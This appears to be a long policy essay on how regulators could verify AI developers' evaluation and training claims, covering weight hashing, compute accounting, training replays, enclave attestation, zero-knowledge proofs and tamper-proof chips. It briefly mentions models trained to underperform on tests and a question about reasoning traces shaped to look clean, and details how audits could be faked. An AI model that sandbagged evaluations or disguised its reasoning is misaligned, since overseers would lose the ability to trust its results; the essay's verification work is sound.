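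This could happen by accident if a routing error sent the test to an old checkpoint, and the developer might sincerely report that the Commission had tested the current one. The power to switch off logging has the same weakness, because the Commission can't see from outside whether a server has stopped recording. The Commission should therefore assume that the developer may have seen any task it sends, and use new tasks for the next model.

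Inspectors with employee-level access use the same internal tools and accounts as the developer's engineers, so the developer can't easily give them a different model without also giving it to its own staff. For released models, inspectors can also send some of the same tasks through anonymous customer accounts and compare the answers, provided both routes have the same filters. Running the model on a machine that the regulator controls is a stronger option.

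| Where the test runs | What the regulator still takes on trust | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers, over the internet | Which model answers, which filters apply and whether anyone records the tasks | Theft of the regulator's login |
| A regulator-controlled machine on the developer's premises | That the developer supplied the right weights and software | Inspectors learn or remove secrets |
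| Government computers | That the developer supplied the right weights and software | Theft of the weights from the government |

If the regulator runs the model on a machine it controls, it can hash the weights itself and compare the result with the hash the developer committed to on the day of the original test. It also knows which prompts went in and that no hidden filter changed the answers. The developer could still have committed to the wrong file. To check, the regulator can run the same prompts through that model and the public service and see whether they behave alike.

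### Is it safe to let regulators in?

Developers have good reason to fear theft of the weights, and every additional copy increases the risk. The Decoder reports that Politico raised a related concern in May, when it asked how the Commission would protect its access to a powerful model. The spokesman promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics. A government that wants a hacking model's weights should be able to explain how it will protect them.

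For most tests, it is best to leave the weights at the developer's premises, on a machine in a locked room with no internet connection. If the machine must send data out, the room's operators can limit the speed. A trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each take up two terabytes. Over a link that carries 10 kilobytes a second, which is plenty for test results, a thief would need more than six years to send them all. The limit doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so the room also needs guards and searches.

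If the Commission tests over the internet instead, the power to disable logging could make a stolen login more dangerous, because the developer might not notice the thief. The Commission would have to monitor its own account as closely as the developer would have with logging on.

Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to most tests, because running 200 biology tasks reveals almost nothing about how the developer trained the model. Access to source code and weights carries more risk, and the regulation allows it only where it suits the purpose of the evaluation. Experts must commit to confidentiality, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them.

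Under the regulation, outside lawyers and technical advisers who see the Commission's case file on behalf of an accused developer must tell the Commission if they join that developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation. Article 3 has no matching rule for experts who have examined a model for the Commission, though they may know far more that a competitor would want. These experts are still bound by confidentiality, but a developer would reasonably prefer a waiting period as well, and the Commission could put one in its contracts with them.

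Developers' staff could fairly add that regulators may test badly. A clumsy government test that finds nothing is worse than no test if the developer can quote it as official reassurance. The Commission can reduce this risk by treating its own low score as weak evidence and never letting it replace a higher score from someone else. It can also require the developer to disclose the best prompts and tools its engineers have found, then bring in experts to improve on them. If the developer's engineers think the test is still poor, they should be allowed to run a better one on the regulator's machine while inspectors watch.

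## Checking training records that cannot be reproduced

A regulator with the weights could repeat the biology test in an afternoon on a few dozen chips, but repeating the training run that produced them could take thousands of chips and several months. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that routinely repeated training runs would have to spend as much on computing for audits as all AI developers combined.

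Even with that money, the regulator would probably not get the same weights, because computers round their results. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they split long sums into parts and may add the parts in a different order each time. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), results can differ even on the same hardware if it schedules the work differently.

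Small differences between runs carry over into later steps, so the results of two runs diverge even when the developer has reported the training truthfully. If the regulator repeated the whole run and got a different hash for the final weights, it still wouldn't know whether the developer had lied.

### What depends on the records

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls the full history of a training run its training transcript. The transcript consists of the training settings, the data in the order the model received them, and the checkpoints saved during training. The developer also has computing records, which show how many chips it used, for how long, and when the run crashed.

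Some legal duties depend on these records. A developer whose model is just above the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations has a reason to undercount the operations used in training. The Act's documentation rules also cover training data.

Safety claims can also depend on training records. In the biology example, the developer might explain the 14% score by saying it removed papers on dangerous pathogens from the training data. If that is true, the low score is more believable. METR's question about whether OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to produce clean-looking reasoning traces also concerned training records.

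### Do the numbers fit together?

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The regulator can calculate the same total from the hardware. Suppose the developer used 16,000 chips, each capable of 989 trillion operations a second, and ran them at 40% of that speed on average. The run would take about 66 days to reach that total. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, drew 1.4 kilowatts, the run would use about 35 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $50 million. The regulator can check these figures against the electricity supplier's and cloud company's own sales records.

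The two calculations must give the same answer:

6 × parameters × tokens = chips × speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' maximum speed that goes into useful arithmetic. To report a smaller total, a developer has to change at least one number on each side. For example, it could claim 4 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, which gives 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold, but it would also have to change at least one hardware figure.

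| False entry | What could contradict it |
|---|---|
| 4 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion | The log of how many tokens each training step used |
| 105 billion parameters instead of 400 billion | The size of the weights file |
| 4,300 chips instead of 16,000 | Purchase or rental records, and the power bill |
| 18 days instead of 66 | Invoices, and the dates on the checkpoints |
| 11% utilization instead of 40% | The time each training step took |

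The easiest lie is to falsify both the token count and the utilization, because both figures come from the developer's own logs and no supplier can contradict them. Inspectors could check by watching the cluster run a few training steps. It would process about 2.6 million tokens a second at 40% utilization, but only about 0.7 million at 11%. The developer could slow the cluster down for the visit, but would then have to explain why it had paid for 16,000 chips and wasted most of their capacity.

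This check works well on one published training run. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gensyn trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 chips for 27.8 days. The paper gives a speed of 169,400 tokens a second for the settings used in that run. At that speed, the run would process 407 billion tokens in 27.8 days, which is within 2% of the declared figure.

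The rule of six operations per parameter per token implies a utilization of 3.4%, while the paper reports about 5%. Two facts explain the difference. The 5% comes from tests without the hashing that slowed the real run, and the company counted some operations the rule leaves out. An honest developer could easily cause a false alarm this way, so the regulator should define utilization before asking for it.

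In the same run, Gensyn's chips drew about half their maximum power on average while doing only about 5% of their maximum useful arithmetic. A power bill can therefore show that chips were busy, but not how much useful arithmetic they did. If other work shares the data center, the bill gives only an upper limit on the energy the run used.

Utilization also varies among honestly reported runs. An ordinary version of Gensyn's model ran at between 27% and 41%, depending on the number of chips. The cross-check should therefore expose a developer that reports a quarter of its real total, but it is too imprecise to show whether a run took 0.9 or 1.1 × 10^25 operations. It also covers only the final run. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers train many versions and may release only the last.

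### Claims about data

The totals would be the same if the developer replaced a trillion tokens of novels with a trillion tokens of virology. The regulator needs other evidence to check claims about data, and Shen and colleagues argue that most transparency laws don't provide it. They describe three fallacies: lawmakers require disclosures too vague for their purpose (the specification gap), don't ensure that companies comply and tell the truth (the enforcement gap), and assume that accurate information will change how companies behave (the impact gap).

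California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. After industry objected, lawmakers changed the required "description" to "a high-level summary" and let developers give ranges for the number of data points. Google's disclosure is one brief statement covering all its generative AI services. It concedes that the data "may include" copyrighted material, and few facts could prove the statement false. xAI has sued to block the law, arguing that it destroys trade secrets and compels speech.

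The law names no agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues compare this with American food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found in random samples that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet federal agencies later stopped checking labels by random sampling. Food is also much easier to test than a model.

A regulator usually can't verify a general claim about training data by questioning the model. A model may be unable to reproduce a paper it trained on, and models can sometimes complete a passage word for word even though it wasn't in their training data. Shen and colleagues conclude that regulators may need the dataset itself, or complaints from people who know the disclosure is wrong.

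Shen and colleagues are right that access to the model is not enough, but access to the dataset is not enough either. A regulator could search all 15 trillion tokens for pathogen papers and find none because the developer had removed them from the copy it handed over. They distinguish between showing that the developer used the disclosed data and showing that it used nothing else. The second claim requires evidence that connects the dataset to the weights.

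### Re-running a sample of the training

Partial re-execution provides this evidence by repeating small pieces of the run. A scheme that combines the main published ideas would work as follows.

1. Before training, the developer hashes every document in the dataset. The combined hash sets a public random-number generator, which produces the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals. It lists the data used in each segment between two checkpoints and sends the regulator hashes of the checkpoints and lists.
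3. The regulator picks some segments at random after it has the hashes.
4. The developer supplies the checkpoints and data for those segments. The regulator compares them with the hashes, loads each starting checkpoint and trains it on the same data in the same order.
5. The regulator compares its final weights with the developer's.

Because of rounding, the last comparison needs a tolerance. Choi and colleagues use

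error = distance between the two sets of final weights / average distance moved from the starting checkpoint

An honest segment gives a small error. If the developer invented the final weights or used different data, the error should be larger.

Suppose the developer divided its run into 1,000 segments and used undeclared data in 100 of them. A random draw of 30 segments would include at least one of those 100 about 96% of the time. Re-running 30 segments takes 3% of the original computing, or two days on the developer's cluster. It would take about six days on the UK's Isambard-AI supercomputer if its chips were as fast as the developer's. But if the developer used undeclared data in only ten segments, a draw of 30 would include at least one of them 26% of the time. The regulator would need to re-run about 260 segments, more than a quarter of the training run, to have a 95% chance of including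 one.

Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could repeat a chosen segment of training on its own cluster and save checkpoints at shorter intervals, so the regulator would have to re-run only a small part of that segment.

Storage is another expense. A checkpoint must include the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight, so one checkpoint of a 400-billion-parameter model could take five or six terabytes. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for scientific research, draws segments after each pass through the data, and the scientist then deletes the rest. A developer that trains on its data only once could delete nothing until the end, so a regulator would have to draw segments more often, perhaps daily.

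### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

The idea of re-running segments comes from proof-of-learning, a 2021 method for settling who owns a model, based on the idea that only the company that trained it should have a convincing set of checkpoints leading to it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed using the method to check that a developer had trained only on data from a public trust. It noted that the starting weights must not already have been trained on a private dataset, since every later segment would still pass the check.

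Researchers soon found ways to fake a training history. Someone could choose starting weights close to the finished model, select or alter the data so that each step moved the weights in the desired direction, or join the records of two different runs. All seven inventors of proof-of-learning later helped write the paper *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think* (2023).

Choi and colleagues responded with a stricter standard, proof-of-training-data, which should hold even if a dishonest developer can spend more on computing than the original run cost. Step 1 above is their defense against hand-picked starting weights and data. Changing one character in one document produces different starting weights and a completely different data order, so the developer can't tailor the data to a result it already has.

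The regulator can also use a statistical test. For a while after a model trains on a document, it predicts that document unusually well, so the regulator can check whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data the developer claims to have just used. Testing 1% of the data this way, and checking the data order, takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. In experiments on a model with 124 million parameters, the test exposed invented checkpoints and could detect when the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data in a segment.

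This test can't find extra data, because the regulator doesn't know which documents to look for. The regulator can find it by re-running the segment of training that included it. Choi and colleagues detected a segment with 5% extra data from a different source, but they concede that their methods would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments.

That weakness matters for the biology example. Suppose the developer secretly kept 15 billion tokens of pathogen research, which is 0.1% of the training data, or about 1.5 million papers of 10,000 tokens each. If the developer spread the papers evenly, they would make up 0.1% of each segment, a fiftieth of the share that the researchers detected, and their effect might be too small to distinguish from rounding differences. If it put them all in one of the 1,000 segments, a draw of 30 would miss that segment 97% of the time.

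### What newer methods add

Donaghy and colleagues made every chip add numbers in a fixed order and process the same data in the same sequence, so anyone can repeat a training step on an ordinary computer and get identical weights. The regulator then no longer has to allow for small differences in the weights, which could hide undeclared data. Even one undeclared document in a step should change the hash of the weights. Repeating every step would still cost at least as much as the original run, so the company wants many volunteers to check different steps.

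The method is far too slow for a frontier developer. According to the paper, it takes about five times as long as ordinary training, and the speeds reported with hashing switched on imply nearly seven times. At the lower figure, the 66-day run would take 11 months on the same chips. The low-precision arithmetic that Gensyn used to limit the slowdown also made the model somewhat worse at predicting text.

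In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) address the second hiding place by checking many single updates during training instead of a few long segments afterwards. Their software records a small fingerprint of the weights at every update and immediately replays a random 1% of updates. If each update uses 16 million tokens, the hidden pathogen papers would fill about 940 updates, even if the developer packs the papers together. The chance that the software replays none of those updates is 0.99^940, or less than one in 10,000.

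| Method | Cost | Largest model tested | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues' statistical tests | 1.3% of the training computing | 1 billion parameters | They miss extra data |
| Donaghy and colleagues' exact replay | About five times ordinary training, plus the replays | 1.6 billion parameters | The slowdown |
| Liu and Sharma's fingerprints and replays | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2 billion parameters | The checker runs on the developer's machine |

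Liu and Sharma report that the method detects, with near certainty, data added, removed or substituted in amounts large enough to corrupt a model. They also tried to alter a trained model without changing its fingerprint, and could not change its behavior much without being caught. A 19% increase in training time would add about 12 days to the 66-day run. A developer would resist that, but a regulator could reasonably ask for it in a few high-risk cases if the method worked at this scale.

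Two obstacles remain. The model in the example is 200 times larger than any these researchers tested, and it runs on thousands of chips instead of a handful. Liu and Sharma also assume that the developer can't forge or modify the checking program, although the developer controls the machine it runs on. They disguise the program's code to make tampering difficult, which might stop a careless researcher but is weak protection against a company with billions of dollars at stake. Secure chips might protect the program better.

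Choi and colleagues' main defense fails for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the developer can't commit to the order of data that doesn't exist yet. For now, the regulator would have to inspect the code that generates and scores the attempts. METR's question about reasoning traces also concerns this stage of training.

### Training that nobody declared

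All these methods check only runs that the developer has declared. A developer could pass every check and still train another model on undeclared computers, or continue training the final declared checkpoint on pathogen papers elsewhere. If it released the further-trained model, a regulator that could hash the released weights would see that they didn't match the last declared checkpoint, but if it kept the model for internal use, there would be no released weights to compare.

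The most detailed proposals against undeclared training come from research on international treaties, which assumes that a government might be hiding it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in two. Inspectors have to account for all the work done in known data centers and make sure that nobody has a hidden one.

Both this paper and Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting for known data centers. The developer lists everything its chips did, inspectors re-run a sample, and the developer must then show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run.

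A developer with 40,000 chips has about 350 million chip-hours a year. At 40% utilization, a run of 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 2% of the total. Gensyn lost almost 6% of its time to failures and engineering problems, so ordinary downtime could easily be long enough to hide such a run. A developer's account of its chip-hours therefore has to include idle and crashed chips, with evidence that they were idle.

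A dishonest developer could also fill the gap with work it never did. Baker and colleagues warn that it could list the same job twice or submit code containing pointless calculations that it never ran. Inspectors can look for duplicates, but the pointless calculations are harder to find.

To make cheating riskier, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into the chips
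- taps on the network cables between them
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The technical layers are not ready. A tap on a connection that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples, and nobody knows how to prove from those samples what a cluster was doing. According to the paper, cheats could probably get around the first three layers until research advances considerably. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start with little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a secret run and how loyal those people are.

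Scher and Thiergart would look for hidden data centers by tracking chips from the factory. They chose this approach because few companies make the chips and a developer can spread one training run across several small sites. Inspectors could count the chips in each building and install cameras to check that they stay there. The paper also suggests limiting the connections between small groups of chips that a developer says it uses only to answer users. A group of 128 chips could still send out text, but its connection would be too slow for efficient training with other groups.

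National regulators have an easier job because a company can't call on a state's secret services to hide a data center, but they also have less reach. The European Commission can ask a developer for a list of its computers, but it would struggle to send inspectors to a site in the United States. It could still require a yearly account of chip-hours and compare this with the records of cloud and electricity companies where it can get them. It could also ask to interview the engineers who assign chips to jobs, since a secret run on 16,000 chips would be hard to hide from them.

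## Proving an evaluation result without handing over the model

A regulator that runs the biology test on its own machine in a locked room needs the developer to let inspectors near its weights, but if the test runs on the developer's servers, the developer can read the regulator's 200 tasks. Ideally, the developer would keep its weights secret, the regulator would keep its tasks secret, and both would get a score that neither could have faked. A sealed area on a computer chip can come close to that ideal. A mathematical proof can hide the weights without relying on a chip maker, but the developer still sees the tasks.

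### Running the test in a sealed part of a chip

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer with encrypted memory. The computer's owner can start it and shut it down, but is not supposed to be able to read or change what happens inside. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software it has loaded. The chip can then produce an attestation, which is a statement containing that hash and other data, signed with a private key designed never to leave the chip. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key, then compare the hash with that of software they have inspected.

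*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a design and a prototype for running AI safety tests like this. For the biology test, it would work as follows.

1. The regulator and the developer agree on the public software that will run in the enclave. Anyone can rebuild it from its source code and get the same hash.
2. The enclave starts and creates a new pair of keys. The chip attests to the software's hash and the public key, so both sides know that only this software holds the private key.
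3. The developer encrypts its weights for the enclave. The regulator does the same with its 200 tasks and the code that marks the answers. Neither can open the other's files.
4. The enclave decrypts and hashes both sets of files. It runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area that stops a malicious test or model from tampering with the rest of the software.
5. The chip signs an attestation that links the hash of the weights, the hash of the test and the score. The enclave publishes this in a public log and shuts down, which erases the weights and the tasks.

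The regulator gets a signed record that contains the model's hash, the test's hash and the score, which was 28 of 200 tasks solved. If the signed score had been 34 and an employee had changed it to 28, the signature check would fail. The regulator can also compare the model's hash with the one the developer filed for its release candidate, to confirm that the developer didn't test last month's checkpoint instead.

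A score from 0 to 200 contains less than eight bits of information, so it reveals almost nothing about the weights. But the developer can't read the regulator's marking code, which could be designed to leak parts of the model. The public software therefore has to block all output except the score.

This protects the developer, but it also keeps the transcripts from the regulator. A reasonable compromise would be for the enclave to encrypt the transcripts so that only the regulator can read them. They contain the regulator's own questions and the kind of answers a customer could get anyway. The developer would want to approve the software that writes the transcripts.

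### How the prototype performed

Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves to test Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: XSum (summarizing news articles), MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and ToxicChat (checking for toxic answers). The enclaves could not use GPUs, the chips that normally run AI models, so the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits and ran the model on ordinary processors.

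| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The paper's headline cost for the prototype is 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that ratio fits the table's middle column, which has no enclave. At the table's prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU.

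If each of the 200 biology tasks takes one attempt of 100,000 tokens, the prototype would need about 126 days for the whole test and the GPU little more than a day. Most of the slowdown comes from the lack of a GPU, not from the sealing. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with enclave-capable GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference. The penalty may be even smaller. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 chip in which the enclave reduced speed by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one.

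Model size is a harder problem, because a frontier model needs many GPUs working together and the enclaves that Schnabl and colleagues considered in 2025 could not span more than one GPU. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would support enclaves spanning multiple GPUs.

For models that don't fit, Schnabl and colleagues propose an optional preparation step in which an enclave compresses the model and attests that the small version came from the large one. The developer can then release the full model and offer the audit of the compressed one as a valid approximation. A regulator should not accept this for dangerous abilities. The compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit version, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in.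 With a release limit of 15%, even a much smaller drop in score could turn a fail into a pass.

### What the attestation leaves open

An attestation covers one model, one test and one score. If the developer owns the test, it can run ten attested audits, all with valid signatures, and send the regulator only the lowest score.

Keeping the test secret largely prevents the developer from repeating it without the regulator's knowledge. Each enclave has a new key, so the regulator has to encrypt its tasks again for every run and can count how often it has done so. The developer can still practice on similar tasks of its own. Preventing hidden repeats may be the best reason for a regulator to write its own questions.

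The attestation also can't show that the prompts were good or that the model performed as well as it could. If the marking code contains the bug that hid a dozen correct answers, the chip will still sign the wrong score.

The attestation also doesn't show that the public is using the same model. Schnabl and colleagues' protocol adds a stage for this, in which the released model also runs in an enclave. The enclave won't start unless the hash of the weights matches the audited one, and each answer comes with an attestation linking the prompt, the answer, the model and its audit score. The developer would have to put its system prompt and safety classifiers in the enclave too, because the hash of the weights doesn't cover them. Users could keep the attestations and later show a regulator what an audit had missed.

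### Whom the regulator still has to trust

The chip maker could sign a false result, and so could anyone who stole its signing keys. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on chips from several makers. Each added chip makes the result harder to forge, because a forger would have to defeat all of them, but it also makes the weights easier to steal, because a thief would need to break only one. Two makers seem a sensible maximum for a frontier model.

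Song notes that GPU attestation also ties a developer to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A developer that uses those chips would have to move its model to other hardware for the test, which might slightly change the model's answers.

Both sides also rely on the software. They can both inspect the public part, but only the regulator can see the secret tasks and marking code. A developer that thinks its score is unfair can't check the marking, so the law should let it ask for an independent reviewer.

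Physical custody matters because whoever holds the chip may have a motive to attack it. Since 2025, researchers have continued to find weaknesses in such chips, including ways for someone who controls a machine to interfere with its protected memory. The regulator has to worry that a developer hosting the machine could forge a score, while the developer has to worry that the model could be stolen if the machine is in a government building. A locked room with guards from both sides is still useful, and the enclave then adds protection in case a guard is bribed.

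### Proving the computation with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without seeing the secret information behind it. Here, the statement is that the model with a given commitment, which works like a hash of its weights, produced a particular answer to a particular prompt. To check the proof, the regulator needs the commitment, the prompt and the answer, but not the weights or a GPU.

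Running a model consists of an enormous number of additions and multiplications. The developer records every intermediate value and commits to the record. Its software then turns the rules of the computation into equations between polynomials. The two sides of an equation are the same polynomial exactly when every step is correct, and two different polynomials of degree d can have equal values at no more than d points.

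The regulator's software therefore doesn't need to repeat the steps. It compares the two sides at a random point, chosen from q possible values. The chance that a false computation passes is at most

d / q

If d is a million and q is 2^124, this is less than one in 10^31. In practice, the developer's software gets the random point by hashing the commitment. The developer can't tailor the record to the point, because changing the record would change the hash and therefore the point. The software also mixes random numbers into the values it discloses so that they reveal nothing about the weights. Real systems need many such checks, and the proof is only as strong as the weakest of them.

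With zero-knowledge proofs, the developer has to run the computation, so it has to know the questions. Other methods can run a model on encrypted questions, but *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that they add significant overhead. A regulator that relies on zero-knowledge proofs therefore needs new tasks for every model.

### From 250,000 parameters to 400 billion

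South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied such proofs to whole evaluations in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. Their software converts a model into equations, runs the test as usual, and then proves that the model produced each answer. The developer can publish all the proofs together, which reveals the model's answers, or add another proof that reveals only the final score.

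The method worked for small models, such as image classifiers. The language model tested had 250,000 parameters, and proving one token took 46 minutes. At that speed, proving the 20 million tokens for the biology test would take about 1,760 years on one machine, even though the tested model is 400,000 times smaller than the one in the example. Checking a proof took less than three seconds.

Progress since then has been fast, though some claims are hard to assess. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* discusses a 2025 preprint that reported 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model but did not describe its experimental set-up. *NanoZK* (2026) measured complete proofs only for small blocks of a model and extrapolated to the size of GPT-2. A regulator should ask which figures are measurements.

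The largest model with published measurements is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Anthropic and outside collaborators proved its outputs with FlashProve, a prototype released in November 2026. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). At that speed, proving 1,000 tokens takes about nine seconds. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove the same number of tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

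In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes a rival system that can prove longer texts but does not fully hide the weights. He estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them, so he recommends the system for open-weight models.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400 billion parameters, 17 billion active | 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
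| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Cost compared with ordinary inference | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | 41 to 50 times the computing time |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two speeds are not directly comparable. By default, a FlashProve proof takes the preceding text as input and checks only the next token, the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, including how the model chose each one and why it stopped. Solberg points out that someone could cut a reply short and FlashProve would accept it as a shorter reply.

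### Could these systems prove the biology score?

If the test consisted of 200 multiple-choice questions of up to 1,024 tokens each, FlashProve could probably prove the result. Each answer would be a single letter, so one proof per question would be enough. One GPU would need about half an hour to make the proofs, which would take up 3.8 gigabytes. An ordinary computer could check them in about an hour. The regulator would see the letters and count the 28 correct ones itself.

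Proving the version in which the model uses tools and writes 100,000 tokens per task isn't currently feasible, because that is nearly a hundred times FlashProve's maximum length and six times Sable's longest measured text. The computation needed for attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones, also grows with the square of the length. Even a proof about the model wouldn't show that a web search or laboratory software returned the results shown in the transcript.

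The amount of computing would be a smaller obstacle if the methods could handle such lengths. Proofs that took 94 times as much computing as the ten-attempt biology test would still use less than 0.04% of the operations in the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A developer may be able to afford that multiplier for an annual safety test, even though it would ruin a chatbot business.

Accuracy is more troubling. FlashProve and Sable avoid rounding differences between machines by proving the output of a copy of the model that uses only whole numbers. Solberg reports that Sable's copy picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's copy differs from the 16-bit model at 7% to 9% of positions, depending on the text. Overall scores can still be close, and two models Solberg tested stayed within 1.7 points of the originals on standard benchmarks. But the biology score is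 one point below the limit, so a proof about the copy wouldn't show whether the original passes.

Song, an independent researcher, objects that customers don't use the whole-number copy. His system checks random samples of the real model's computation and allows for normal rounding. But at its default settings, a developer could substitute just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. That might be good enough for a customer worried about receiving a cheaper model, but it is too loose for a safety limit of 15%. Reducing the tolerance to a tenth of the tokens requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. His complete tests also used much smaller models.

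Proofs could be more useful for checking which model the public is getting. South and colleagues propose that a developer answer customers immediately and prove an answer only when someone challenges it. If a developer secretly used another model for 10% of its answers, 60 random challenges would include at least one of those answers 99.8% of the time. The developer would have to commit to its answers before learning which ones the regulator had picked, and serve the exact version of the model that its proofs cover.

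This method requires the regulator to trust the software, though not a chip maker. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to verify the theory behind FlashProve and to write a slow reference checker. The fast checker agreed with the reference checker on every test proof, but Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. The time a proof takes might also reveal information about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left for later, according to Infobae.

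Anthropic suggests that regulators could use the method to enforce a rule that developers serve only approved models. Neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to adopt the system, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which cites TechCrunch. Researchers are also working on proofs of training, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports measurements on models with up to 13 billion parameters.

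### Chips that would report on everything they run

An enclave can attest to a test run inside it, but not to what the developer does on its other chips. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) are a proposal to close this gap. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency, each AI chip shares a tamper-proof case with a second chip called a guarantee processor. All data going in or out passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt it and sign statements about it. If someone opens the case, the device erases its signing key and might also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

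The guarantee processors could combine their records, so a developer with thousands of chips could prove a fact about all of them without revealing the details. For example, it could prove that it had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing power. In principle, it could also prove how many times it had run the biology test on those chips, which would expose the nine missing runs. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chips could also test a model during training and stop the training if its score exceeded a limit.

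A refusal would be only as reliable as the test. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has solved the problem of models trained to underperform. A guarantee processor might be able to show that no such training took place, but the researchers consider this very difficult while keeping the training private.

The proposal dates from April 2025 and describes devices that developers could not yet buy. Its supporters are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn that existing commercial security chips are designed for lower-stakes uses and often rushed to market. They prefer an open design that rival countries examine together, particularly for the device's case, because physical tamper protection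 is less mature than cryptography.

Countries would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart a random one in 1,000 finished devices. The chance of finding at least one bad device in a batch that contains n of them is

1 − 0.999^n

which is 63% if there are 1,000 bad devices. A secret training run might need that many. But the same formula gives a 0.1% chance of finding a single bad device, and one may be enough to steal a model. It could also be enough to sign a false score for a test small enough to run on it. Factory checks therefore protect training limits much better than they protect individual test results.

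FlexHEGs would not cover the many AI chips already in use. A regulator would have to register those chips separately or wait for developers to replace them. For the next few years, requiring ordinary enclaves for a few high-stakes tests would be more realistic.

### Could a regulator demand such a proof today?

Section 165 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act comes closest to letting a regulator require proof of an evaluation result, though only from financial firms. If a bank made claims about an AI model it used for lending decisions, the regulator could plausibly require an attested test. Requiring a zero-knowledge proof would be harder to justify as reasonable if the model was too large or the texts too long for existing software.

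The EU's power to evaluate models is another possible basis. Since the European Commission can demand access to the weights, it could probably run its own evaluation in an enclave, which is less intrusive. This would also reassure a developer that Commission staff could not copy the model. An Article 91 request for information is a weaker basis, because producing a new cryptographic proof goes well beyond handing over information the developer already has.

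The state laws provide even less basis for requiring attested tests. The power in New York and Illinois over the "form and the manner" of a disclosure statement probably doesn't extend that far. If New York's AI office used its rulemaking power instead, a developer could challenge the rule. An attestation would serve the purpose of Illinois's machine-readable summaries well, but the statute doesn't require one.

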